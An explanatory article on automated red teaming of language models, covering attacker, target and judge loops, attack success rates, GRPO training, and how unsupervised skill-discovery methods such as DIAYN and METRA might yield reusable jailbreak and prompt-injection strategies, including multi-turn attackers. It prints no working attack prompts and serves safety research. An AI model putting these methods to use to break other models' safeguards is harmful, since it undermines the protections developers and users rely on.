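# Skill discovery for AI red teaming: learning reusable attack strategies

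## What is the difference between an exploit, a strategy and a skill?

Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for unsafe behaviour so that its developer can fix it. For language models, this began as manual work. People typed requests, rephrased them, and noted which ones the model answered when it should have refused. Developers still employ human red teamers, but they now give much of the work to other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes the company's in-house attacker model, gives two reasons: human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they do not produce enough successful attacks to train a model against.

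An automated set-up has three parts. The attacker, usually a language model, writes the probes. The target is the model under test. The judge, which may be another language model or a smaller classifier, scores the target's answers. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li et al., 2026) describes this as a loop. The attacker turns a harmful request q into a message x, the target returns a reply y, and the judge assigns a score based on q, x and y. The attempt counts as a success if the score reaches a preset threshold. The request q is the intent, which stays the same across attempts while the attacker varies only how it presents the request.

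Most systems of this kind output a list of messages that worked. Each message is an exploit, a single input that works for one intent on one target. An attack strategy is a general way of framing a request that an attacker can apply to many intents. A skill is a strategy stored in a form that the attacker can call again. By analogy, the exact sentence that sold one sofa to one customer in a furniture shop is an exploit, and showing the most expensive sofa first is a strategy. That strategy becomes a skill when the shop trains an employee to use it or writes it in the staff manual, so that it can be used again with other customers.

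A developer who receives five hundred successful prompts can't tell from that number whether the model has five hundred weaknesses or two. If 480 of the prompts use the same pretext, the total mostly measures how long the attacker ran, and blocking those wordings leaves the pretext available for the next request. A list of strategies comes closer to a count of weaknesses, and the developer can use each strategy to generate new test cases, including cases for intents that nobody has tried yet. In one example from OpenAI, an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the material a model reads. Attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the models in between on many kinds of attacks, so that discovery alone does not explain the drop.

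Automated attackers have been better at producing prompts than strategies. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier methods typically achieved diversity or effectiveness, but rarely both. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, have worked for decades on a similar problem called skill discovery. Applying their ideas to red teaming first requires describing a conversation in reinforcement learning terms.

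### A conversation as a decision process

The standard description is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it faces next. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) applies this model to red teaming. The state is the dialogue so far, and the action is the attacker's next message. In the transition to the next state, that message and the target's reply are added to the dialogue. Because the target samples its words, the same message can lead to different states, with probabilities that depend on the target. The reward comes from a judge, in this case LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. The reward is the probability LlamaGuard gives to "unsafe" for the target's reply, minus the same probability for the attacker's message.

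The last component is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a message that brings no reward now but leads to a reward of 1 two turns later has a value of 0.81. An attacker that learns these values can choose a message with no immediate reward, which an attacker that considers only the next reply would have no reason to send.

If the conversation has a single turn, the process has only one decision, so there is nothing to plan. Belaire and colleagues point out that several well-known methods run for many rounds but treat each round as a fresh attempt, so the target never sees the earlier exchanges. They argue that this often inflates success rates, because it withholds context the target could have used to defend itself. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of multi-turn attacker. An open-loop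 attacker writes all its messages in advance. A closed-loop attacker reads each reply before writing its next message, so it is the only one of the two that uses the state to decide what to write.

A drawback of this formulation is that an attacker almost never meets the same state twice, because the number of possible dialogues has no limit. The reward may also arrive only at the end of a long exchange, which makes it hard to tell which message led to it.

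### Options

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in each state. An ordinary policy picks one action, observes the result and picks again. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, wanted to treat a longer course of action as one choice, and called it an option. Formally, an option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
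- π, the policy, chooses the actions while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is that the door has opened.

The same triple fits a conversation. Suppose a customer in the furniture shop has gone back to one sofa twice without mentioning money, and a persistent salesperson sets out to learn the customer's budget. The initiation set contains every conversation in which the customer has shown interest but has not named a price. The policy is to ask which room the sofa is for, mention a price range and watch the reaction, and return to the budget if the customer changes the subject. The option ends when the customer names a figure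 or refuses outright, or after five exchanges. It is "temporally extended" because the salesperson's one decision governs perhaps five messages. The salesperson has no fixed script, since the third message depends on the customer's answer to the second.

The limit of five exchanges requires a slightly wider definition of an option. In the basic definition, β depends only on the current state, which here is the transcript, and the transcript does not show when the salesperson began asking about money. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option started.

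When an option ends, a policy over options chooses the next one, in the terms of Sutton and colleagues. In an attacker, the selector does this. Sutton and colleagues also show that a single action is an option that lasts one step, so an attacker that picks one message at a time is the framework's simplest case.

A hierarchy helps by reducing the number of decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission contains 1,000 actions, but a high-level controller that chooses a new subgoal every three seconds makes only ten choices. Conversations have far fewer steps, so the saving is smaller. A selector whose options last five turns makes four choices in a twenty-turn dialogue. Bista also warns that badly chosen subgoals or unstable stopping rules can make learning worse than it would be without a hierarchy.

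### Three things called a skill

Bista lists options, skills, subpolicies and macro-actions as names for much the same idea. Papers on attackers use "skill" more loosely, for at least three things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

One is the option just defined.

Another kind of skill is a policy that takes a label as part of its input. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) trains a single network that takes the state s and a latent skill variable z and gives the probability π(a | s, z) of each action a. The network behaves differently with z = 3 than with z = 4, and the paper calls the policy with z held fixed a skill. The label stays the same for the whole episode, a convention that *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still follows. In a red-teaming version, the skill would therefore run from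 the start of the conversation to its end, with no initiation set or termination rule of its own. The labels have no meaning before training. They acquire one when the training objective, which is based on mutual information, rewards the network for behaviour from which an observer could guess z.

The third is a written instruction file. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, which the agent has in its context from the start. The agent reads the rest only when the task seems to call for it. Wen and colleagues use this format for an attacker. Its initial library contains sixteen ways of rewriting a request, which they distilled from earlier research.

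*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for language-model agents, connects such files to options. It defines a skill as four components (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C corresponds to an option's initiation set, π is again the policy, and T corresponds to the termination condition. R, which options lack, is a callable interface with a name, parameters and a return type, through which an agent or another skill can invoke the skill. By this definition a prompt template is not a skill, because it is fixed text with no condition for its use and no rule for stopping.

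Skills resemble options less closely in practice than in notation. Each rewriting skill in Wen and colleagues' library produces one message, then the surrounding program checks the result and picks another skill. Treated as an option, each skill lasts a single step. A system can therefore have a large library of skills without planning across a conversation. Writing a procedure down also doesn't make it useful. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark of ordinary agent tasks on which human-curated skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

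| Sense of "skill" | What the system stores | When it starts and stops | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | A policy and two rules | By its own initiation set and termination condition | Yes if someone wrote it by hand, usually not if it consists of learned weights |
| Policy with a latent label | One network and a set of values of z | At the start and end of the episode | No, only samples of its behaviour |
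| Instruction file | Text, sometimes with scripts | The agent decides from the description, and the surrounding program often decides when to stop | Yes |

### Success rates and query budgets

Nearly all the evidence on attackers is reported as an attack success rate (ASR). The simplest version, ASR@1, is the share of intents for which a single attempt succeeds. ASR@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, as *SEMA-Auto* (2026) and many other papers define it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

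An attacker with p = 0.2 on every intent has an ASR@1 of 20% and an ASR@10 of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, so it can look weak or strong depending on how many attempts it is allowed. A second attacker with p = 0.4 on half of the intents and p = 0 on the rest also has an ASR@1 of 20%, but its ASR@10 is just under 50%, so ASR@1 alone does not distinguish the two. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not describe an attacker that revises its message after each refusal.

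A skill library's ASR@k depends on which skills the k attempts use. An ASR@10 can come from ten samples of one skill or one sample from each of ten skills, and only comparing the two shows whether the extra skills add anything.

The query budget, the number of times an attacker may call the target, can even decide which method looks better. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven published attacks under shared budgets. With five calls per request, a method that searches through a tree of rewrites had a success rate of 60.5%, and a method that only resamples random variations of the request had 43.5%. With a hundred calls the order reversed, at 91.5% and 96.0%. The paper counts calls to the target because every attack on a closed model has to make them and providers limit them. It records calls to the attacker model separately, since a method can reduce its target calls by making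 many calls to the attacker model.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much as the number of attempts does. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of attacks with a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model that followed a rubric for useful harmful content. They also sent fifty harmful requests, with no attack applied, a hundred times each to one small open-weight model. The phrase-matching judge counted all fifty as successes, and the stricter judge counted half. A high ASR@100 can therefore come largely from repetition, so a strategy deserves credit only if it beats the plain request with the same number of attempts.

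Some sources aggregate attempts in other ways. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rate that counts an intent only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. The attacker with p = 0.2 would succeed on all ten attempts in about one of every ten million sets of ten. OpenAI reports the average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If those failures were independent and evenly spread, an attacker with a thousand attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

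### GRPO

Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as comparing several answers to the same question. In red teaming, the question is an intent. The attacker writes a group of G attacks for it, the judge gives each attack a reward rᵢ, and each attack receives the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attack in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 against 0 for the others, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If four in eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a rare success on a hard intent gets a larger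 advantage than a routine one. When all eight receive the same reward, σ is zero, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. The formula does not reward attacks for differing from others in the group, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow range of attacks.

### Three tests for a skill library

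A library of learned skills is more useful to a developer than a list of prompts if the skills are distinct and transferable, and people can understand them.

Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. A classifier could tell apart two skills that open with different greetings and then make the same argument, but a developer would rightly count them as one strategy. Ten different skills are also of little use if the selector nearly always picks the same one. Training can reduce variety too. In three runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the spread of the attacks fell by more than a third while their success rate kept rising.

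A strategy transfers if it succeeds on a target or an intent that was not used to find it. A skill can transfer across intents but not across targets, working for many intents on one model and for none on the next. To test transfer across targets, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against one target and then tried them on three others held out of training. A fair test also needs the same budget and the same judge for every method, with the plain request as a baseline. A strategy that fails to transfer is still informative to the developer of the original target, but the search may have to be repeated for every new model.

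The requirement that people understand the skills is the most open to dispute. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks directly in training its production models, which can work even if nobody can say what the attacks have in common. A reasonable way to test understanding is to show a person several attacks from one skill, ask what tactic they share, and then see whether the person can pick out a new example. An instruction file already describes the skill in words, while a value of z comes with no description, but the file may be wrong about why the attack works. Developers need this understanding to judge whether a fix covers the whole tactic or only the examples that the attacker happened to produce.

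## How can an agent discover skills without being told what they are?

Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward designed for a particular task. Unsupervised skill discovery instead rewards an agent for developing several behaviours that an observer can tell apart, without specifying what those behaviours are. Researchers developed the idea in grid worlds, simulated robots and video games, and have only recently tried it on language models.

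Suppose the furniture shop employs four salespeople, and the manager pays a bonus that depends on how easily an observer can identify the salesperson from a transcript with the names removed. Nobody tells the four how to sell. If they all sell the same way, the observer can only guess and the bonus is zero. If one talks mostly about price and another about comfort, the observer does better and the bonus rises, so each has a reason to find a style the others don't use.

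### From VIC to DIAYN

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC, 2016) applied this reasoning to options. In VIC, an option runs until the policy chooses a special termination action, and only its final state distinguishes it from other options. If two of an agent's three options always end in the same state, the agent effectively has two options. VIC therefore maximises the mutual information between the option and its final state.

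Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about one variable falls when you observe another. For a skill label Z and a state S, it is I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z|S], where H[Z] is the entropy of the label, or the observer's uncertainty about it before seeing the state, and H[Z|S] is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With four equally likely skills, H[Z] is the natural log of 4, about 1.39. The mutual information is also 1.39 if the state always identifies the skill, because H[Z|S] is then zero, and it is zero if the state provides no information about the skill.

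DIAYN (*Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach et al.) uses every state along the way instead of only the last one. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli et al., 2021) describes VIC's skills as differing in their destination and DIAYN's as differing in their path.

DIAYN also fixes the distribution from which it draws skills, whereas VIC learns it. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC samples the more distinctive skills more often, so the others get too little training to improve. On a simulated running robot, VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills, while DIAYN kept training all of them because it draws each with equal probability. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that a fixed uniform distribution is no limitation in principle if the label is continuous, because the policy can reproduce any distribution over behaviours by responding in the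 same way to a whole range of labels.

### The objective

DIAYN maximises

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S),

where A is the action. The term I(S;Z) is large when the skill determines which states the agent visits. H[A|S] is large when the skills, pooled together, act in varied ways. The subtracted term, I(A;Z|S), is the information that an action gives about the skill to someone who already knows the state. Subtracting it forces the skills to differ in the states they reach, because an outside observer can't see actions that change nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup: if the cup doesn't move, nobody can tell how hard the arm is squeezing.

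The expression becomes simpler once the mutual information terms are written out as entropies. I(S;Z) is H[Z] − H[Z|S], and I(A;Z|S) is H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]. H[A|S] then cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

The uniform choice of skill already puts H[Z] at its maximum. A small H[Z|S] means that the skill can be inferred from the state. The last term, H[A|S,Z], is the randomness of the actions within one skill, and DIAYN's objective increases with it. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds this randomness to the reward with a weight of 0.1.

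H[Z|S] depends on p(z|s), the true probability that skill z is running given state s. Computing this probability would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN replaces it with q(z|s), a classifier called a discriminator that is trained to predict the skill from the state. On average, log q can't exceed log p, because the average difference between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is never negative. Replacing p with q therefore gives a lower bound on F, which DIAYN maximises. A better discriminator tightens the bound.

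The reward for visiting state s while running skill z is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

In each round of training, the agent draws a skill, follows it for a whole episode and receives this reward at each state. The discriminator is then trained to predict the skill from those states. Because the policy and discriminator are trained toward the same goal, the process avoids much of the instability of adversarial training.

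With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, and the reward depends on how much probability the discriminator gives to the right one:

| Probability given to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

Strouse and colleagues convert the average reward into an effective number of skills by undoing the logarithm. A steady reward of 1.28 corresponds to 3.6 skills, and a reward of 0 corresponds to one skill, however many labels there are.

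Simulated robots learned varied skills without being given a task. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged one learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. On some standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

### Why trivial differences are enough

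The table also shows the method's weakness. Once the discriminator is 90% confident, making the skills more different can add at most another 0.11 to the reward. The reward is no higher for two skills that differ in every respect than for two that differ in one detail the discriminator can reliably detect. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces this to the definition of mutual information, which ignores the distance between states. Moving all the states ten times further apart would leave it unchanged. The paper reports that in control tasks, such objectives often produce simple, static behaviours that cover little of the environment. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that discriminator-based objectives can saturate, leaving behaviours that differ only subtly.

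In text, four different greetings would earn the full 1.39, even if the four salespeople then all made the same pitch. Eysenbach and colleagues meant the randomness term to counter such trivial differences. A robot that moves as randomly as it can will wander into the states of neighbouring skills unless its own are far away, so randomness pushes the skills apart. That pressure is much weaker when the state is a transcript, because the greeting stays in it and can identify the skill even if the attacker chooses all its later words at random. The discriminator scores each state, so the greeting would earn the full reward again at every later turn. Comparing states instead of actions, as DIAYN does, does not help, because an attacker's message becomes part of the next state. VIC would have the same problem, because the final state of a conversation is the entire transcript.

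Better optimisation doesn't remove the difficulty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a five-state environment in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Any set of skills that is optimal under DIAYN's objective learns this fact at most half the time, although an agent could learn it every time. An agent's skills can therefore be as distinguishable as possible and still leave the most informative action untried. This matters for red teaming, which aims to find out what the target does in situations nobody has tested. The example was built to expose the failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

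### Two repairs from control tasks

Strouse and colleagues address the problem that a discriminator discourages exploration. When a skill reaches a state that the discriminator has not been trained on, the discriminator cannot identify the skill confidently, so the reward is low. The policy learns to stay in states where the discriminator is already accurate, even if a little more training would have made the skill easy to identify from the new state.

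One remedy is to train several discriminators and give the agent a bonus where their predictions differ. The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose there are two discriminators and two skills. If one discriminator assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to skill 2, the average prediction is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of 0.69, and the separate entropies are zero, so the bonus is 0.69. If both predict fifty-fifty, the bonus is zero. The first case suggests a lack of data, which another visit can supply. In the second, both predictions indicate that the skills look alike, and only a change of behaviour will help. With this bonus, agents learned more skills in a four-room grid world and across 57 Atari games, and the gain was larger than with general-purpose novelty bonuses.

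The bonus shrinks as the discriminators come to agree, and the basic reward still cannot exceed log N for N skills. An attacker with four skills would already reach that maximum by using four greetings that the discriminators can reliably tell apart. Optimistic exploration might lead it to try unfamiliar conversations, but it would have no reason to keep them once the bonus faded.

METRA, the method of Park and colleagues, measures how different two states are by their distance in a learned space. A function φ maps each state to a vector in that space, under the constraint that states one step apart have vectors at most 1 apart. A skill z is a direction in the space, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, the distance travelled in that direction. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, so the total reward depends only on how far along z the agent ends up from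 its starting point. A robot that leans slightly to the east might earn 1, and one that walks ten steps east might earn 10. DIAYN would reward the two equally if its discriminator recognised both.

The underlying measure is temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It doesn't depend on how the state is represented, so it also works when the agent sees only pixels. Park and colleagues tested the method in five environments and report that it is the first to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone.

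There is some dispute about why METRA works. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA's way of learning φ closely approximates a standard lower bound on mutual information, and that its policy objective amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. The paper uses this result to derive a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performs about as well as METRA on six control tasks. If this analysis is right, maximizing mutual information was a sound starting point that mainly lacked an incentive to explore.

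Neither account applies easily to conversations. Transcripts only grow, so a conversation that opened with one greeting can never turn into one that opened with another. Every six-turn transcript is also six turns from the start, whichever tactic it contains, so temporal distance on raw transcripts would mostly reward an attacker for talking longer. A useful distance for red teaming would have to be small between two wordings of the same pretext and large between two different pretexts.

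### The same objective on a language model

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies mutual-information skill learning to language models that solve mathematics problems. It addresses the problem that a model trained only to get its first answer right tends to give nearly the same answer each time, so further attempts add little. Its measure is pass@k, the equivalent of ASR@k for correct answers.

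They illustrate the cost of repetition with a formula borrowed from survey sampling. If the outcomes of k attempts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten attempts correlated at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. At that correlation even an unlimited number of attempts is worth only 2, while ten attempts correlated at 0.1 are worth more than 5. For an attacker that succeeds on 20% of single attempts, a correlation of 0.5 would cut ASR@10 from 89% to about 33%. Shah and colleagues call the formula crude. It comes from the precision of an average, and the chance of at least one success follows it only loosely.

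UpSkill doesn't change the model's architecture. It puts a short prefix, with the word "Strategy" and a number from 1 to 5, in front of the question, and draws the number at random during training. GRPO then trains the model on a reward for correctness plus a weighted reward for making the answer specific to its number. To compute the specificity reward, UpSkill takes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, divides its probability under the given number by its average probability under all five, and sums the logarithms of these ratios. It uses the model's own probabilities in place of DIAYN's discriminator.

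The token-level sum can exceed the mutual information it stands in for. With five labels, mutual information can't exceed log 5, or about 1.61. But UpSkill's average gives the five labels equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed which label is in use, so each token can add as much as 1.61. In one training run the reward averaged 8.05. A distinctive greeting therefore earns less than wording that stays distinctive to the end, as it would if the whole answer were in another language.

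Shah and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 2,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. With the new reward, each model answered once per label. The percentages below are pass@5, with one figure for each training run that the paper reports:

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
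| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 86.0 | 87.2, 89.8 | 91.2, 91.6, 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.4 | 87.6, 93.2 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.6 |

Qwen's headline gain of 3.4 percentage points is the difference between the average of its runs with the mutual-information reward and the average of its runs with only the correctness reward. Comparing the best run in each group gives 3.2 points. Llama's gain is 3.6 points by averages but only 0.8 by best runs, or four questions out of 500, and its best correctness-only run was more accurate on a single attempt (84.2% against 78.0%). The table excludes runs in which correctness did not improve or the mutual-information reward did not rise, and only one of the four Llama configurations with that reward passed this filter. The Qwen result is more convincing because all three runs with the reward beat both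 runs without it, and single-attempt accuracy also rose.

The smallest model ended almost ten points below its starting score, and some of its runs repeated a word or phrase endlessly. Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size and heavy prior training were the cause. A penalty for drifting from the original model largely prevented the damage, but in a run with no correctness reward it left pass@5 only 0.8 points above the starting score.

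Qwen's pass@5 rose from 86.0% to 91.2% when it was trained with the mutual-information reward alone, without information about which answers were correct. Training with ten or twenty labels did not improve pass@k, perhaps because a word problem has only one or two broad solutions. On a programming benchmark, models trained with the mutual-information reward generally did no better than those trained without it, and Llama did clearly worse.

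The strategies are much as one would expect from the saturation argument. In one Llama model, label 2 produced clean step-by-step solutions, label 3 began by restating the problem, label 4 was long-winded, label 5 resembled label 2, and label 1 was often chaotic and solved only 54.6% of the problems. In a Qwen model, some labels produced answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that token-level differences tend to reflect formatting or paraphrase. Such differences can evidently help a model reach a correct answer on one of five attempts, but few people would consider them distinct ways of solving a problem.

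### What the theorem assumes

Shah and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the improvement in pass@k, both of which rise with the mutual information between label and answer. Variety can help even when average accuracy stays the same. If two independent attempts at a problem each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If the attempts use different strategies, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with 10%, the average is still 50%, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%.

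One of the proof's two assumptions is that the strategies, averaged together, reproduce the original model exactly. The main experiments on word problems don't satisfy it, because the correctness reward moved the average away from the original model and there was no penalty for drifting. The runs that combine the mutual-information reward with such a penalty come closer to satisfying it. In those runs, pass@5 rose by 4.0 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama.

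The other assumption matters more for red teaming. It requires a strategy's chance of success to differ from the original model's by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between their answers. Four strategies that open with different greetings but make the same argument violate this, because their texts are easy to tell apart and their success rates are identical. The lower bound guarantees that more mutual information brings more success, but it assumes that differences in the answers affect success, which an attacker would need to establish.

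### What an attacker would need in addition

Instead of the transcript, the discriminator would need a description of the conversation that keeps the strategy and drops the wording. A model could produce this description by naming the tactic. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 published tactics, though only to analyse the results. A discriminator that saw only the tactic's name could not distinguish four attacks that open with different greetings but make the same pitch, so the skill reward would be zero. But an attacker rewarded for differences between listed tactics has no incentive to find one that is missing from the list.

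Work outside red teaming suggests more open-ended descriptions. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the state of a video game with facts such as how much wood the player has and whether a table is in place. Similar facts could describe the sales conversation, such as whether the customer has named a budget or refused to. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains an encoder, a network that turns behaviour into vectors, on examples of recognisable movements, and then begins skill discovery. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a variant of VIC that distinguishes skills by the changes they cause instead of the states they reach. By that standard, two salespeople would count as different if customers responded differently to them. In red teaming, the attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks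 via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) already earns a diversity reward based on learned components of strategy.

UpSkill's results suggest that basing the reward on meaning will take some work. Shah and colleagues tried a second reward that used an off-the-shelf encoder to compare the meaning of answers instead of their tokens. They estimated the mutual information from only thirty answers per question, and the estimates were noisy enough to destabilise training. In Qwen, some strategies became incoherent or repetitive.

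Skill discovery also needs a reward for effectiveness. DIAYN's runner learned to fall over because falling over is easy to recognise, and most recognisable ways of writing to a chatbot would be just as useless as attacks. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to steer discovery away from useless or hazardous behaviour. A red-teaming system already has a judge, whose score could replace UpSkill's correctness reward.

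The two rewards would be hard to balance. In one Llama run with a heavy weight on mutual information, that reward ended high while accuracy on the training problems fell to 1.0%. Shah and colleagues found that such collapses often came from separate "gibberish" modes, which are perfectly distinguishable from one another. The trade-off was milder in a toy arithmetic task with a very small model. Training for correctness alone gave 79.3% on both pass@1 and pass@5, so the extra attempts added nothing. With the mutual-information reward, pass@5 rose to 89.7% but pass@1 fell to 39.0%. A red teamer who can make many queries might accept that trade-off, since one success is enough to reveal a weakness. When the toy model started out stronger and was trained with a penalty for drifting, the best weight on mutual information was zero. By analogy, the method may help most against targets that the attacker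 seldom beats.

### Has anyone trained such an attacker?

Eight searches in December 2026, seven of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found no red-teaming attacker trained with a mutual-information skill objective. They could have missed a paper that uses different vocabulary, and they would not have found unpublished work inside companies.

The closest related methods found take their categories from people. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) conditions its attackers on attack styles and risk categories that its designers defined by hand. *Red-Bandit* (2025) trains separate add-on modules for a single attacker model, using prompts that specify a style. Both have something like a latent label, but its meaning is set before training starts. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains an attacker to sample varied, effective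 prompts without using categories or labels, so a developer can't call up one of its strategies again. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards diversity between strategies, and the skills of Wen and colleagues are written procedures.

Like UpSkill, *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) includes a skill-discovery loss of this type in training a language model to represent text with discrete codes. Jiang and colleagues found that fully autonomous discovery remains rare among language-model agents, and that even systems built to explore usually rely on people to define what counts as progress. As one way forward, they suggest adapting unsupervised skill discovery, using repeated patterns in an agent's own records as clues to where one skill ends and the next begins.

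## Can an attacker learn strategies that extend over a whole conversation?

If an attacker is rewarded only when the target complies, it can't tell whether its earlier messages helped. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It is severe in attacks that take several turns, because the target usually complies late in the conversation, if at all.

Attacks seem to succeed more often in longer conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that its conversations succeeded more often than single messages written for the same intents, and that the gap widened with the number of turns.

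The simplest way to train a multi-turn attacker is to score each reply for harmfulness and reinforce the messages that drew the highest scores. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *TROJail* that this method gives almost no reward to a harmless-looking opening, even if the later success depends on it. In the successful conversations they examined, the harmfulness score jumped only at the final turn.

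Another approach is to score the final reply and give every message in the conversation the same credit, as GRPO does in its usual multi-turn form. This reinforces useless messages in successful conversations and discourages useful ones in failed conversations.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of the earlier exchanges in a successful attack are necessary. They deleted one earlier exchange at a time, kept the attacker's last message and had the target answer it again. The new answer was safe for 47.1% of the deleted exchanges, so these seemed necessary, while the other 52.9% seemed redundant. In failed conversations, deleting an exchange produced a success 5.9% of the time. These estimates are rough because the target samples its answers, so a new answer may be safe by chance. Also, if two exchanges serve the same purpose, deleting either one alone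 makes both look redundant.

### Two policies and two critics

Belaire and colleagues divide the attacker's work between two policies. Each turn has four steps:

1. The high-level policy reads the conversation sₜ and the intent σ, and produces a guide gₜ, a short instruction about how to approach the next message.
2. The low-level policy reads the conversation and the guide, and writes the message aₜ one token at a time. It learns about the intent only through the guide.
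3. The target, which sees the whole conversation, replies with vₜ.
4. LlamaGuard scores the message and the reply.

Each policy has a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a choice. One critic rates guides and the other rates tokens. Training uses proximal policy optimization, which uses a critic's estimates to improve a policy in small steps.

The value of a guide is

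Q₁(sₜ, gₜ, σ) = E[R(vₜ | sₜ, aₜ) − R(aₜ | sₜ) + γV₁(sₜ₊₁, σ)].

Both R terms are the reward described earlier, LlamaGuard's score for the reply minus its score for the attacker's message. E averages over the messages and replies that might follow, and V₁ is the average value of the guides that the policy would produce next. A guide's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the value of the conversation it leads to, discounted by γ = 0.99.

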